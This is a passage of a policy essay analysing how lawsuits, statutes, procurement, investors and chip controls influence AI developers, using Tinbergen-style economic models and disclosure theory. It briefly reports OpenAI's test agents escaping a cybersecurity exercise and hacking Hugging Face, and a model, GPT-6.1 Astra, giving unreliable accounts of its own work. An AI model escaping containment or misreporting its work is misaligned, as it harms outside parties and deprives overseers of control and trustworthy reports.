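The state's investigation has already revealed more incidents than OpenAI had made public. OpenAI admitted 80 or more to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them, Xinhua reports. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson objected that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major lab has identified. The objection is self-interested, but if prosecutors rely on what companies have admitted, they may find it easiest to sue the one that admits the most, and its rivals may decide to say less.

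Other states have sued over harm to ordinary users. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, accusing it of concealing ChatGPT's risks while marketing the chatbot to the public, including children. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the suit as the first such case. The Associated Press counted at least eight state lawsuits over ChatGPT by November.

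The prospect of a lawsuit can affect a launch long before anyone sues, because company lawyers will ask what a plaintiff would find in the test results. The lawyers might then support a delay, but they might also tell engineers to put fewer worries in writing, or rely on insurance and settlements to cover the cost of a suit. Having fewer records would hurt an outside body that depends on them, even if the threat of a lawsuit helps it in other ways.

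### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A large customer can set conditions for an AI developer without a new law. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the department later wanted access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The customer was using its buying power to try to remove a developer's restrictions, so purchasing conditions won't necessarily make AI safer.

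After negotiations failed in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk". He issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Beyond ending a contract, the designation allowed the department to stop other companies from using Claude in their work for it, so Anthropic risked losing some private customers too.

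The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains the different results. In August a federal judge in California threw out one designation, finding that it was invalid under the statute and unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. It accepted that the government could treat the software as "subject to manipulation" because Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it.

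The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the definition of a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. They reasoned that a company that trains its model to refuse some tasks might also make it refuse tasks the Pentagon considers authorised. The same reasoning could apply to other developers, since they also train models to refuse some requests.

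On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition summarised in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to one, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

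The Pentagon's pressure did not make Anthropic give up its two restrictions, even though the Pentagon had a great deal of money, made a clear demand and knew whether Anthropic had accepted it. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems, but the September ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it.

The designation may have had more effect on other developers. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the department dislikes could lead to a designation. They were arguing for one side, and their prediction is hard to check because a developer that quietly drops a restriction before negotiations begin will leave little evidence. A developer could also formally satisfy the Pentagon by signing a contract for "all lawful uses" and then supplying a model that still refuses some of them.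 This is roughly the manipulation that concerned the appeals court.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general have the power to protect charitable assets. The company is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, so when it wanted to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, it needed both states' attorneys general not to block the change.

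OpenAI also faced a deadline, which gave the officials a strong bargaining position. In March 2025, SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

Both of them let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025, on conditions:

- The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
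- On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, and can halt the release of a model.
- Delaware's attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes to the company's governance.

California's agreement with OpenAI was binding. It required a committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico story. Bonta also secured OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state.

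Few outside bodies have had this much influence over a release decision. This committee can stop a bad launch rather than just make it more expensive, as a fine does. But the committee learns about models largely from OpenAI's staff, so the company could meet the condition by giving it reassuring summaries to approve. Its power over releases is also less useful for models that the company is only testing. The Hugging Face attack involved two models in testing, one of which OpenAI had not released, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

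Events since the deal have not been encouraging. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to revisit it (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). They argued that evidence from Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, showed that the company had abandoned its charitable mission. Bonta's November lawsuit names both the company and the foundation that was supposed to oversee it.

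If the lawsuit's allegations are true, the conditions did not secure adequate oversight of testing. They could still have prevented other mistakes, but outsiders would need the committee's records to find out. OpenAI attributed the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra to its own standard, so that decision is not good evidence of the committee's influence.

The states have also had less leverage since October 2025. Before then, Bonta could object to the restructuring, and OpenAI had to satisfy him. Now he has to investigate and go to court, and OpenAI can contest every step.

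### Investors and chip suppliers

SoftBank's condition shows how an investor can influence a developer. OpenAI stood to lose up to $20 billion if it didn't restructure by a set date, and it restructured two months early. OpenAI's leaders wanted to restructure anyway, so the condition may have affected the timing more than the decision.

Investors can sometimes reverse a developer's decision. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Microsoft, which had invested billions but had no seat on the board, offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him, and most of the staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

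An investor could use the same kind of pressure to demand more testing, but investors usually profit from faster growth. A developer with several eager investors can also turn down the most demanding one, or placate it with a committee seat and a quarterly briefing.

AI developers can't easily replace chips. In October 2022 the US government began restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips to China to limit what Chinese developers could train. Nvidia responded by designing the H800, which stayed within the limits because it had slower connections between chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 the US tightened the rule to cover the H800, but companies could keep the ones they already had.

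Restricting chips can limit how much computing a developer does, whether or not it tells the truth about its plans. It has little effect on how carefully the developer tests its models. A company with fewer chips might cut safety testing first, since tests use the same chips as training. A supplier could make careful testing a condition of sale, but would then need a way to check that the developer had done it.

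### How the levers compare

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Lever | Legal force | What it changes directly | Evidence of effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding; fines and market restrictions possible since August 2026 | Documents, incident reports, access to the EU market | Companies have answered questions; too new to judge further |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026; up to $1 million per violation | Published frameworks, model reports, confidential incident reports | Did not cover the Hugging Face attack; first public totals due in 2027 |
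| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Published safety information and faster incident reports | Too new to judge |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audits required from 2028 | Outside checks | Too new to judge |
| FTC investigation | Investigation under existing consumer law | Exposure to penalties for deceptive claims | Too new to judge |
| State lawsuits | Binding if a court rules for the state | Liability and required changes to practice | OpenAI admitted about 80 incidents after disclosing 27; the California case is undecided |
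| Government purchasing | Contract terms, plus powers to exclude a supplier | Revenue and access to customers | Anthropic lost Pentagon business but kept its restrictions |
| Approval of corporate changes | Binding conditions | Who controls the company and who can stop a release | OpenAI accepted the conditions; effect on its testing unclear |
| Investment | Contract terms | Money available for growth | OpenAI restructured before SoftBank's deadline |
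| Chip export controls | Binding | Amount and type of computing available | Nvidia redesigned its chips; DeepSeek trained on them |

In the earlier example, a delay for more testing costs a developer $50 million, and outsiders have a one-in-five chance of discovering a failed test. A fine would have to exceed $250 million to make the delay cheaper than launching. Under SB 53 a single violation costs at most $1 million, so the developer would save money by launching even if it were certain to be caught. With a one-in-five chance of discovery, the fines alone would make delay cheaper only if the developer expected to commit more than 250 violations, each carrying the maximum penalty.

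The EU's maximum fine of €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover is large enough to deter the launch, treating euros and dollars as equal. But if the developer expects the Commission to impose a tenth of the maximum, the expected fine falls to €12 million and the developer launches. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these powers, so developers have no past cases to help them estimate how large a fine it would impose.

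## What happens when there are more objectives than levers?

An outside body usually wants several things from AI developers at once. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) lists six aims governments pursue when regulating AI: preventing harm, protecting fundamental rights, promoting innovation, strengthening domestic industry, managing the effects on jobs and services, and guarding national security. CERRE is a European think tank on regulation, and Amazon and Microsoft are among the members that supported the project. CERRE found broadly the same aims in the United States, China, the European Union and a group of "middle powers" such as the UK and Japan. Governments differ mainly in which aim they sacrifice when two conflict.

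### Aims that conflict

Two of the safety aims, preventing misuse and preventing loss of control, can conflict. Misuse is when people use a model to do harm, such as breaking into computers, and loss of control is when the model acts outside its developer's instructions. To learn how much a criminal could do with a model, a developer may have the model's agents attack practice targets. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they escaped and hacked into Hugging Face, so an attempt to measure the danger of misuse led to a loss of control. A developer can also limit misuse by keeping a model in-house, but outsiders are then less likely to notice if its staff lose control of it.

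Openness conflicts with security in a similar way. A developer that publishes a model's weights lets researchers anywhere examine it and lets small companies build on it cheaply. But criminals can also download the weights and try to remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Publishing the details of an incident helps other companies fix the same weakness, but it also helps attackers find the companies that haven't fixed it. That risk is a reasonable argument for keeping California's incident reports confidential, although confidentiality also protects developers from embarrassment.

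More competition gives customers more choice and can speed up innovation, but a developer with many rivals has less reason to trust that they will all wait for safety tests. CERRE points out that a government can monitor a few large firms more easily than many small ones. But those few firms are powerful enough to capture the government that regulates them.

How badly two aims conflict depends partly on the lever. A ban on releasing any advanced model would prevent some misuse, but also a great deal of useful work. A rule that restricts only the most dangerous hacking tasks would prevent much less useful work. A government with several precise levers can therefore get closer to all its aims than one with a single broad lever.

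### Tinbergen's rule

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen worked out how many levers a government needs to reach its targets. Tinbergen (1952), in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, started from the results a government wants and solved for the policy, whereas economists usually take a policy as given and calculate its results. He called a policy inconsistent if no setting of the levers could reach the targets. If many settings could, he called it indeterminate, and the government had to specify its targets more exactly.

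His best-known result applies to linear systems, in which a lever's effect is proportional to its setting and the effects of different levers add up. In such a system, a government can reach any combination of fixed targets it likes only if it has at least as many independent levers as targets.

Suppose a regulator has one lever, *u*, such as the strictness of its rules on releasing models. In this invented example, each unit of *u* raises safety by 2 points and lowers useful deployment by 1 point, and both start at 0. The regulator wants safety to reach 4 and deployment to stay at 0. The safety target requires *u* = 2 and the deployment target requires *u* = 0, so no setting meets both.

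The regulator can still look for the least bad setting. Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett (2011), in *The theory of economic policy*, credit this approach to Henri Theil, who had policymakers minimise a measure of loss when they had too few levers. A common measure adds up the squares of the misses:

(2*u* − 4)² + (−*u* − 0)² = 5*u*² − 16*u* + 16

The loss is lowest at *u* = 1.6, where safety is 3.2, deployment is −1.6, and the loss is 0.64 + 2.56 = 3.2. The regulator deliberately misses both targets, because hitting either one exactly would mean missing the other by more. If it weighted squared misses on safety four times as heavily as those on deployment, the best setting would rise to about 1.88. The choice of weight is political, because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

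If the regulator has a second lever, *v*, that adds 1 point per unit to both outcomes, it can meet both targets exactly. This lever might be free public computing power for safety tests, which would let developers test more and still finish sooner. The regulator needs 2*u* + *v* = 4 for safety and −*u* + *v* = 0 for deployment, so it sets both *u* and *v* to 4/3.

### Levers that repeat one another

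Suppose instead that each unit of the second lever raised safety by 4 and lowered deployment by 2, twice the effect of the first lever on each. Safety would be 2(*u* + 2*v*) and deployment −(*u* + 2*v*), as if the regulator had one lever set at *u* + 2*v*. The second lever would add nothing, and the smallest possible loss would still be 3.2. A government could pass ten laws like this and get no closer to meeting both targets than it could with one, so the independence of the levers matters more than their number.

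A second lever that nearly repeats the first is almost as bad as one that repeats it exactly. If the second lever raised safety by 4 and lowered deployment by 1.9, the two levers would be independent and the regulator could in theory hit both targets. But it would need *v* = 20 and *u* = −38, which means applying the second lever very heavily and relaxing the first even more. An error of 0.1 in either effect of the second lever would then shift that outcome by 2 points.

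Legal limits can also make a lever unusable, because once a fine has reached its legal maximum, the regulator can't use it to correct anything else. Suppose a statute caps *u* at 1 and the regulator has the useful second lever (the one that adds 1 point to both outcomes). The regulator's best option is then to set *v* to 1.5, which misses each target by half a point.

*On the theory of macroeconomic policy* (Tobin, 1990) gives a real example of levers that duplicate each other. Governments manage total spending in the short run mainly with two levers, the budget and monetary policy, and they usually have two targets, full employment and stable prices. Tobin argued that the levers can't achieve both targets because they have nearly the same effects on jobs and prices. The balance between the levers does affect how a country's output is divided between investment and consumption. So whether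 two levers are independent depends on which objectives the government has.

The same is true of fines and audits. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to delay a launch, the expected fine of $40 million was too small. Doubling either the fine or the chance of discovery would raise it to $80 million, so both changes would have the same effect on the launch decision. But they differ if an outside body also wants accurate information, because a bigger fine gives the developer more reason to hide a failed test, while a good audit makes hiding it harder.

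*The Burden of the Debt and Functional Finance*, an account of economic policy after Keynes, describes a related problem that it calls the "common funnel". A government thinks it has two levers for two targets, but both affect the second target only through the first. Several AI laws may share such a funnel if they influence engineers only by making the legal department more worried.

American state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*. It analyses them by the harm they address, the actor they target and the factors that should guide their design, which is also a good way to look for laws that duplicate each other. A law against deepfakes and a law about rogue AI systems address different harms, so they are probably separate levers.

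California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are much closer to each other, because they place similar duties on similar developers to prevent similar harms. The safety duties in the EU's AI Act overlap with them too, although the Commission can go further and remove a model from the market. The Illinois audits could add something new by changing what outsiders know. Chip export controls are also fairly independent, because they limit how much a developer can train regardless of what it reports. OpenAI's safety committee changes who can stop a release. Government purchasing is harder to classify, because a buyer can demand stricter safeguards or, like the Pentagon, fewer.

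### When nobody knows how strong a lever is

Tinbergen's rule assumes that the government knows what each lever does. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, asked what a policymaker should do without that knowledge and found that the best policy could differ significantly from the best one under certainty.

To see why, leave deployment aside and suppose the only target is a safety level of 4. Each unit of *u* raises safety by 2 on average, but the true figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1. A regulator that ignored the uncertainty would choose *u* = 2. But the more it uses the lever, the more any error about the lever's strength matters. The expected squared miss has one part for missing the target on average and another for the spread of possible results:

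(2*u* − 4)² + *u*² = 5*u*² − 16*u* + 16

The best setting is again 1.6. The regulator aims for an average of only 3.2, and its expected loss falls from 4 to 3.2. The algebra is the same as in the first example because uncertainty acts like a second objective of keeping the lever close to zero. Reinhart (2003), in *Making Monetary Policy in an Uncertain World*, calls this Brainard's principle of attenuation: a central bank unsure how strongly its lever affects spending should move it less. Random events that raise or lower safety regardless of the lever don't change the best setting.

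Uncertainty can also justify using levers that would otherwise be redundant. Suppose the regulator has two levers, each with an average effect of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the errors are unrelated. It does best by setting each at about 0.89, which cuts the expected loss to about 1.8. Tobin compares this to an investor holding a mix of assets.

A New York law much like California's may be useful, but only if the two laws would fail for different reasons. Both depend on somebody inside the company recognising an incident and reporting it. If that person stays silent, both laws fail, and the regulator has gained very little from the second. An audit or a whistleblower would be a better complement because it could work when the company's own reporting didn't.

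I don't think Brainard's result is a strong argument for regulating AI gently, because the example treats too much safety as just as bad as too little, and many people consider a catastrophe far worse than a late product. The result also requires the regulator to put probabilities on the lever's possible effects. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, examines an alternative for policymakers who can't do that, which is to choose the setting whose worst case is least bad.

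Suppose the regulator knows only that each unit of *u* raises safety by between 1 and 3. At *u* = 2, safety ends up between 2 and 6, so it misses the target of 4 by at most 2. At Brainard's more cautious 1.6, safety could be as low as 1.6, a miss of 2.4. A regulator worried about the worst case would therefore choose 2. Nobody has good estimates of how most AI laws affect developers' behaviour, and it is unclear whether Brainard's method or the worst-case method suits the problem better.

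### Pairing levers with objectives

Different agencies usually control different levers, so somebody has to decide which agency should pursue which objective. *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy* (Mundell, 1962) showed that a bad choice can make things worse even when a government has enough levers.

Mundell considered a country with a fixed exchange rate that wanted full employment and balanced international payments. It could change interest rates and its budget, and both levers affected both aims. But interest rates had a relatively large effect on international payments because higher rates attract foreign capital. He concluded that the country should use interest rates for payments and the budget for employment.

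Suppose the government does the opposite while it has full employment and a payments deficit. It raises taxes to reduce the deficit, but this threatens jobs. It then cuts interest rates to protect the jobs, and capital leaves the country. The deficit ends up larger than at the start, so the government raises taxes again, and the problem keeps growing.

The invented levers from earlier behave the same way. Release rules (*u*) raise safety by 2 and lower deployment by 1, while public computing power (*v*) raises both by 1. One agency wants safety at 4, and another wants deployment at 0. They take turns, each setting its lever to hit its own target given the other's latest setting. The safety agency always moves first. It controls the release rules in the sensible pairing and the computing power in the reversed pairing.

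| Round | Sensible pairing: both levers at | Safety | Reversed pairing: both levers at | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −4 | −12 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 12 | 36 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 3.75 | −20 | −60 |

The deployment agency moves last in each round, so each round ends with deployment at 0. With the sensible pairing, safety settles towards 4. With the reversed pairing, the swings keep doubling after the first correction. The levers and targets are identical in both cases. As Mundell put it, Tinbergen's principle is about whether a solution exists, and it doesn't guarantee that a government's responses will lead to it.

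Real agencies would probably notice the mistake long before round four, but they could still make a milder version of it. A safety regulator might try to protect competition by exempting small developers from tests, while a competition authority tries to improve safety by blocking mergers. Each would be using a lever that probably affects the other's objective more than its own. The government might do better to apply the tests to any developer with a dangerous model and pay for the small developers' testing.

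### What happens to the work nobody measures

Even a well-chosen lever can distort the work it is supposed to improve. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied agents who divide their attention between several tasks, some of which are harder to measure than others. One example was paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while critics expect teachers to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and more on the narrow skills tested. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina was caught giving her geography pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

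In the model, the agent's burden depends on the total attention it gives to all tasks, so a higher reward for one task draws attention away from the others. The case for rewarding a measurable task therefore weakens as the competing tasks become harder to measure. The best choice can even be to pay a fixed wage and ignore a good measure of performance.

A safety team with 100 hours a week can run the standard tests that a regulator counts, or investigate strange behaviour that no test covers. Suppose, for illustration, that the protection it provides is the square root of the hours on one task multiplied by the hours on the other, so that neither is much use alone. An even split gives 50 units of protection. If a new law rewards standard tests and the team moves to a 90–10 split, protection falls to 30, although the regulator sees 80% more testing. At that split, the team would need about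 167 hours a week to provide as much protection as before.

Several current duties reward things that are easy to check, such as publishing a framework, meeting a reporting deadline or hiring an auditor by 31 December. An outsider can't easily check whether an engineer spent a week on an odd log entry, or whether a manager listened. A rule that requires more standard testing is probably still worth the lost investigation time if a company was doing hardly any testing before. The danger that companies will neglect investigation grows as they get better at the measured tasks and governments keep raising the rewards for them.

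Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest getting around the problem by reducing the rewards for competing activities, which makes the neglected task more attractive without anyone having to measure it. OpenAI's agreement that directors will ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety questions is an attempt at this. They also suggest putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A developer could have one team run the tests that regulators count and another investigate unexplained behaviour, with a separate budget that doesn't depend on test numbers.

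A regulator can also choose between penalising what a company does and penalising the results. Environmental rules, for example, may require particular equipment or set a maximum level of emissions. *Instrument-Based vs. Target-Based Rules* (Halac and Yared, 2018) compares these approaches when the agent (here, the company) is better informed than the principal (the regulator) but biased, and when punishment hurts them both. Withdrawing a popular model from Europe, for instance, would hurt the Europeans who use it. The paper finds that rules about results are better only if the agent's information is precise enough, because a well-informed company can choose the action that produces the required result. A poorly informed one will sometimes miss it through bad luck, and the regulator must then impose a punishment that is harmful to both.

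AI developers are often surprised by their own models, which is a reason to prefer rules about conduct, such as how to contain AI agents during a test. A strong commercial bias towards early release is another reason, because results-based rules become less attractive as the developer's bias grows. But in the principal-agent model, the principal can see the agent's action, whereas outsiders usually can't see how a developer runs its tests.

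Halac and Yared found that the best rule overall combines the two. It limits the agent's action but relaxes the limit when the result is good enough. For AI developers, this might mean capping the number of AI agents in a test and raising the cap for developers with few incidents. But if developers report their own incidents, this would also reward them for reporting fewer.

### Several governments and one company

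The analysis so far has treated the government as a single decision-maker. Tinbergen (1998), in the Cold War-era essay *Problems of planning economic policy*, called this a useful fiction, since even a central government contains many policymakers who don't always act together. For example, in September 2026 Anthropic signed the White House Accord, the Pentagon won a court ruling upholding its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and the FTC was investigating the company.

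State governments also make AI policy. CERRE describes an unresolved tension between the federal government, which puts winning the race with China first, and states such as California and New York, whose laws resemble the Biden administration's earlier approach.

Acocella and colleagues analyse what happens when two policymakers want different values for the same outcome. If only one of them has enough independent levers to reach all its targets, that policymaker determines the disputed outcome and the other has no effect on it. If both have enough, there is no stable result, because the outcome can't have two values at once.

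Suppose a state wants a safeguard at a strictness of 4, the federal government wants it at 0, and each unit of pressure from either moves it by one. The state pushes it up by 4, and the federal government pushes it back down by 4. The state then increases its push to 8, the federal government matches it, and they keep escalating until one reaches its limit. If the state's limit is 10 and the federal government's is 15, the safeguard ends at 0, and the state has used all its influence without raising it. Both would have been better off negotiating, although the federal government would have had little reason to concede much.

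The company also makes its own strategic choices, as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's terms. A developer can release a product in one market and withhold it from another, or tell each of two governments that the other's rules prevent it from doing more.

Governments that agree can still get less than they expect from acting together. A company that has to report the same incident in New York and California will probably write one account to meet New York's shorter deadline, so the second report will add very little. Governments may also rely on each other too much. If California and the EU's AI Office each assume the other is examining a model, perhaps nobody will examine it.

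Tobin suggested extending Tinbergen's theory to coordination among nations. For AI, governments could agree on one form for reporting incidents and divide the work of examining models. This would take time, and each additional lever makes coordination harder because officials have to make it work with all the others. A government can manage only so many policies well, which is a practical reason not to keep adding levers even when Tinbergen's rule seems to require more.

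### Where the analogy fails

Tinbergen's rule is less strict when a government will accept a range of outcomes. In the first example, useful deployment above 0 would count as a miss, which makes little sense. Suppose instead that the regulator will accept safety of at least 3 and deployment of at least −2. Any setting of *u* between 1.5 and 2 achieves both with a single lever.

Some aims also don't conflict. CERRE's *Designing Innovation Friendly Regulation* (2026) argues that well-designed regulation can increase innovation when it corrects a genuine market failure, for instance by making innovation less risky or improving competition. Fixing GPT-6.1 Astra's unreliable accounts of its own work would presumably make it both safer and more useful to a business customer. A rule that encouraged developers to fix such faults could serve both objectives, though it wouldn't let a government set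 safety and usefulness independently.

The effects of real levers aren't linear either. In the example of the delayed launch, a fine has no effect until it passes $250 million, and raising it further has no additional effect. Two laws that duplicate each other can therefore work together even if each would fail alone. If each imposed a fine of $150 million, neither would be enough by itself, but a developer facing both would delay the launch rather than risk $300 million.

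Companies also change their behaviour in response to the levers, as Robert Lucas argued in his 1976 criticism of economic models like Tinbergen's. If a regulator tightens the rules for public releases, a developer might call its next launch a "limited preview". Each unit of *u* might then raise safety by 1 instead of 2, and the regulator would have underestimated how strict it needed to be. Acocella and colleagues reply that this doesn't make policy hopeless, because private firms generally can't offset a policy completely and wouldn't want to. A regulator can try to anticipate the response, but the estimates it made before the law may be of little use.

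The theory also assumes that a government can see how far it is from its targets. In the sensible pairing, safety settled at 4. If the safety agency relies on company reports that overstate safety by 1 point, both levers settle at 1 instead of 4/3. Reported safety is then 4 and deployment is 0, so both agencies believe they have succeeded, but actual safety is 3.

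## When can an outsider rely on what a firm says about itself?

If the safety agency had known that company reports overstated safety by 1 point, it could have subtracted 1 from every report. But an outsider usually doesn't know the size of the error, and a firm that expects the correction can exaggerate more.

Economists studied this problem long before AI companies existed. How far an outsider should believe a firm depends on how closely their interests match, whether the outsider can check the claim, and what the firm would lose if caught lying.

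### Claims that cost nothing to make

"Cheap talk" is a claim that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener can't verify, such as a company's statement that it takes safety seriously. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender and a receiver who hears the sender's message and then acts in a way that affects them both. In the model, the sender in effect tells the receiver only which range the truth lies in.

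Suppose a model's danger is a number between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows it. A regulator wants to set restrictions exactly as strict as the danger requires. The developer agrees that a more dangerous model needs stricter restrictions, but always wants them 10 points looser than the regulator does. Each wants the restrictions to be as close as possible to its own ideal.

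The regulator can't rely on exact reports here. If it believed them, a developer with a danger level of 60 would report 50 and get the restrictions it wanted. A regulator who worked this out would add 10 to every report, the developer would respond by subtracting 20, and soon the regulator could learn nothing from the reports.

A vaguer report can be credible. Suppose the developer says only whether the danger is below or above 70. The regulator sets the restrictions at the midpoint of the reported range, which is 35 for "below" and 85 for "above". A developer with a danger of exactly 70 would like restrictions of 60, which is 25 points from either response, so it is indifferent between them. A developer prefers 35 when the danger is below 70 and 85 when it is above, so it has no reason to lie. With a disagreement of 10 points, the developer can credibly report at most two grades.

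The reassuring report covers a much wider range of danger levels than the worrying one, so the regulator learns more when the developer says a model is dangerous than when it says the model isn't, even though the developer is honest both times.

The number of grades the developer can credibly report depends on the size of the disagreement. If it wanted restrictions only 2 points looser, it could report five. At 25 points or more, the boundary between the two grades reaches 100 and the report conveys nothing. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of lecture slides, describes the two extremes. If the sender and receiver want the same thing, the sender can reveal everything it knows. If their interests are directly opposed, the receiver loses nothing by ignoring the message.

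An outsider should judge a developer's claims subject by subject, because the developer's interests overlap with the government's more on some subjects than on others. Both want to protect the developer's model weights from theft, so a developer that reports an attempted theft and asks for help is probably telling the truth. It has much more to gain from exaggerating when it says its newest model is ready to sell. A developer that deals with the same regulator for years may also tell the truth to protect its reputation, but only if the regulator eventually finds out whether its earlier claims were true.

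### Facts that a firm can prove

Outsiders can check some claims for themselves. If a developer lets them repeat a test on the same version of a model, it can't easily invent the score, although it can still withhold it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of such cases, in which people can withhold information but can't lie, to two 1981 papers, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom. In these cases, firms may voluntarily publish even mediocre results.

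Suppose each firm's product has a quality of 1, 2 or 3, with equal chance, and each firm knows its product's quality from testing. Customers can't see quality directly, so they value a silent firm's product at the average quality of all silent firms' products. Every firm wants customers to value its product as highly as possible.

If all the firms stayed silent, customers would value every product at 2, so a firm with quality 3 would do better by publishing its result. Once those firms have published, the silent ones have an average quality of 1.5, so the firms with quality 2 publish too. Only the firms with quality 1 are still silent, and customers can infer that any silent firm has quality 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

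Unravelling depends on customers noticing a firm's silence and thinking about the reason for it. They also have to know that the firm has a result to publish. Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, showed in 1985 what happens when they don't know this.

Take twelve firms, six of which have no result, perhaps because the test was too expensive or broke down. The other six have tested, and two of them have each quality. The firms with quality 3 publish as before. The ten silent firms then have an average quality of 1.8, so the firms with quality 2 publish as well. That leaves eight silent firms: the six untested ones, whose quality averages 2, and the two that know their quality is 1. Their average is

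(6 × 2 + 2 × 1) / 8 = 1.75

A firm with quality 1 gets 1 if it publishes its result and 1.75 if it keeps quiet, so it hides the result and the unravelling stops. Untested firms lose out, because customers can't tell them apart from the two that are hiding results and so value their products at 1.75, when they are worth 2 on average.

Even slight doubt about whether a firm has a result is enough to make hiding a bad one worthwhile. If only one firm in ten had no result, silence would be worth 1.25, which is still better than 1.

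An outside body could restart the unravelling by making firms disclose which tests they have run, even if it let them keep the scores private. A firm that admitted running a test but withheld the score would reveal that the score was bad. Leading medical journals introduced a similar rule in 2005, when they began refusing to publish clinical trials that researchers hadn't registered at the start. This made it harder for drug companies to hide failed trials.

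Forcing firms to publish every result can also discourage them from testing. In the example, a firm that can hide a bad result gains from testing, because it ends up with 3, 2 or 1.75, an average of 2.25, while an untested firm gets 1.75. If a law made it publish whatever it found, testing would bring 3, 2 or 1, an average of 2. Customers would also value untested firms at 2, because no silent firm would be hiding a bad result, so the firm would have no reason to pay for a test. A duty to publish results therefore needs a duty to run the tests as well.

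AI developers run so many tests that outsiders rarely know which results exist. If a system card has no score for a particular hacking test, the developer may have skipped the test or left out a result it disliked. A developer could also run a test five times in slightly different ways and publish only the best score, which would be true but misleading.

### When lying is worth the risk

If firms can lie as well as stay silent, the outsider needs a penalty. The arithmetic is the same as for the fine on launching a model that failed its tests, so a firm that cares only about money will report honestly if

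chance of detection × penalty > gain from misreporting

The gain from lying depends partly on how the outside body treats firms that tell the truth. Suppose a firm that admits a violation pays a fine *S*. A firm that conceals one pays nothing if it gets away with it, and if somebody catches it, it pays *S* plus an extra penalty *F* for lying. With a chance of detection *p*, honesty is cheaper when

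*S* < *p*(*S* + *F*), which means *F* > *S*(1 − *p*)/*p*

If *p* is one in five, the extra penalty for lying has to be more than four times the fine for the violation. Increasing only the fine for the violation makes lying more attractive, because an honest firm always pays the increase and a liar pays it only one time in five.

A regulator can also reduce fines for firms that confess, as the US Environmental Protection Agency has done since the 1990s for companies that report and correct their own violations. If a firm has a one-in-five chance of being caught and faces no extra penalty for lying, confessing is worthwhile only if the reduced fine is less than a fifth of the usual one.

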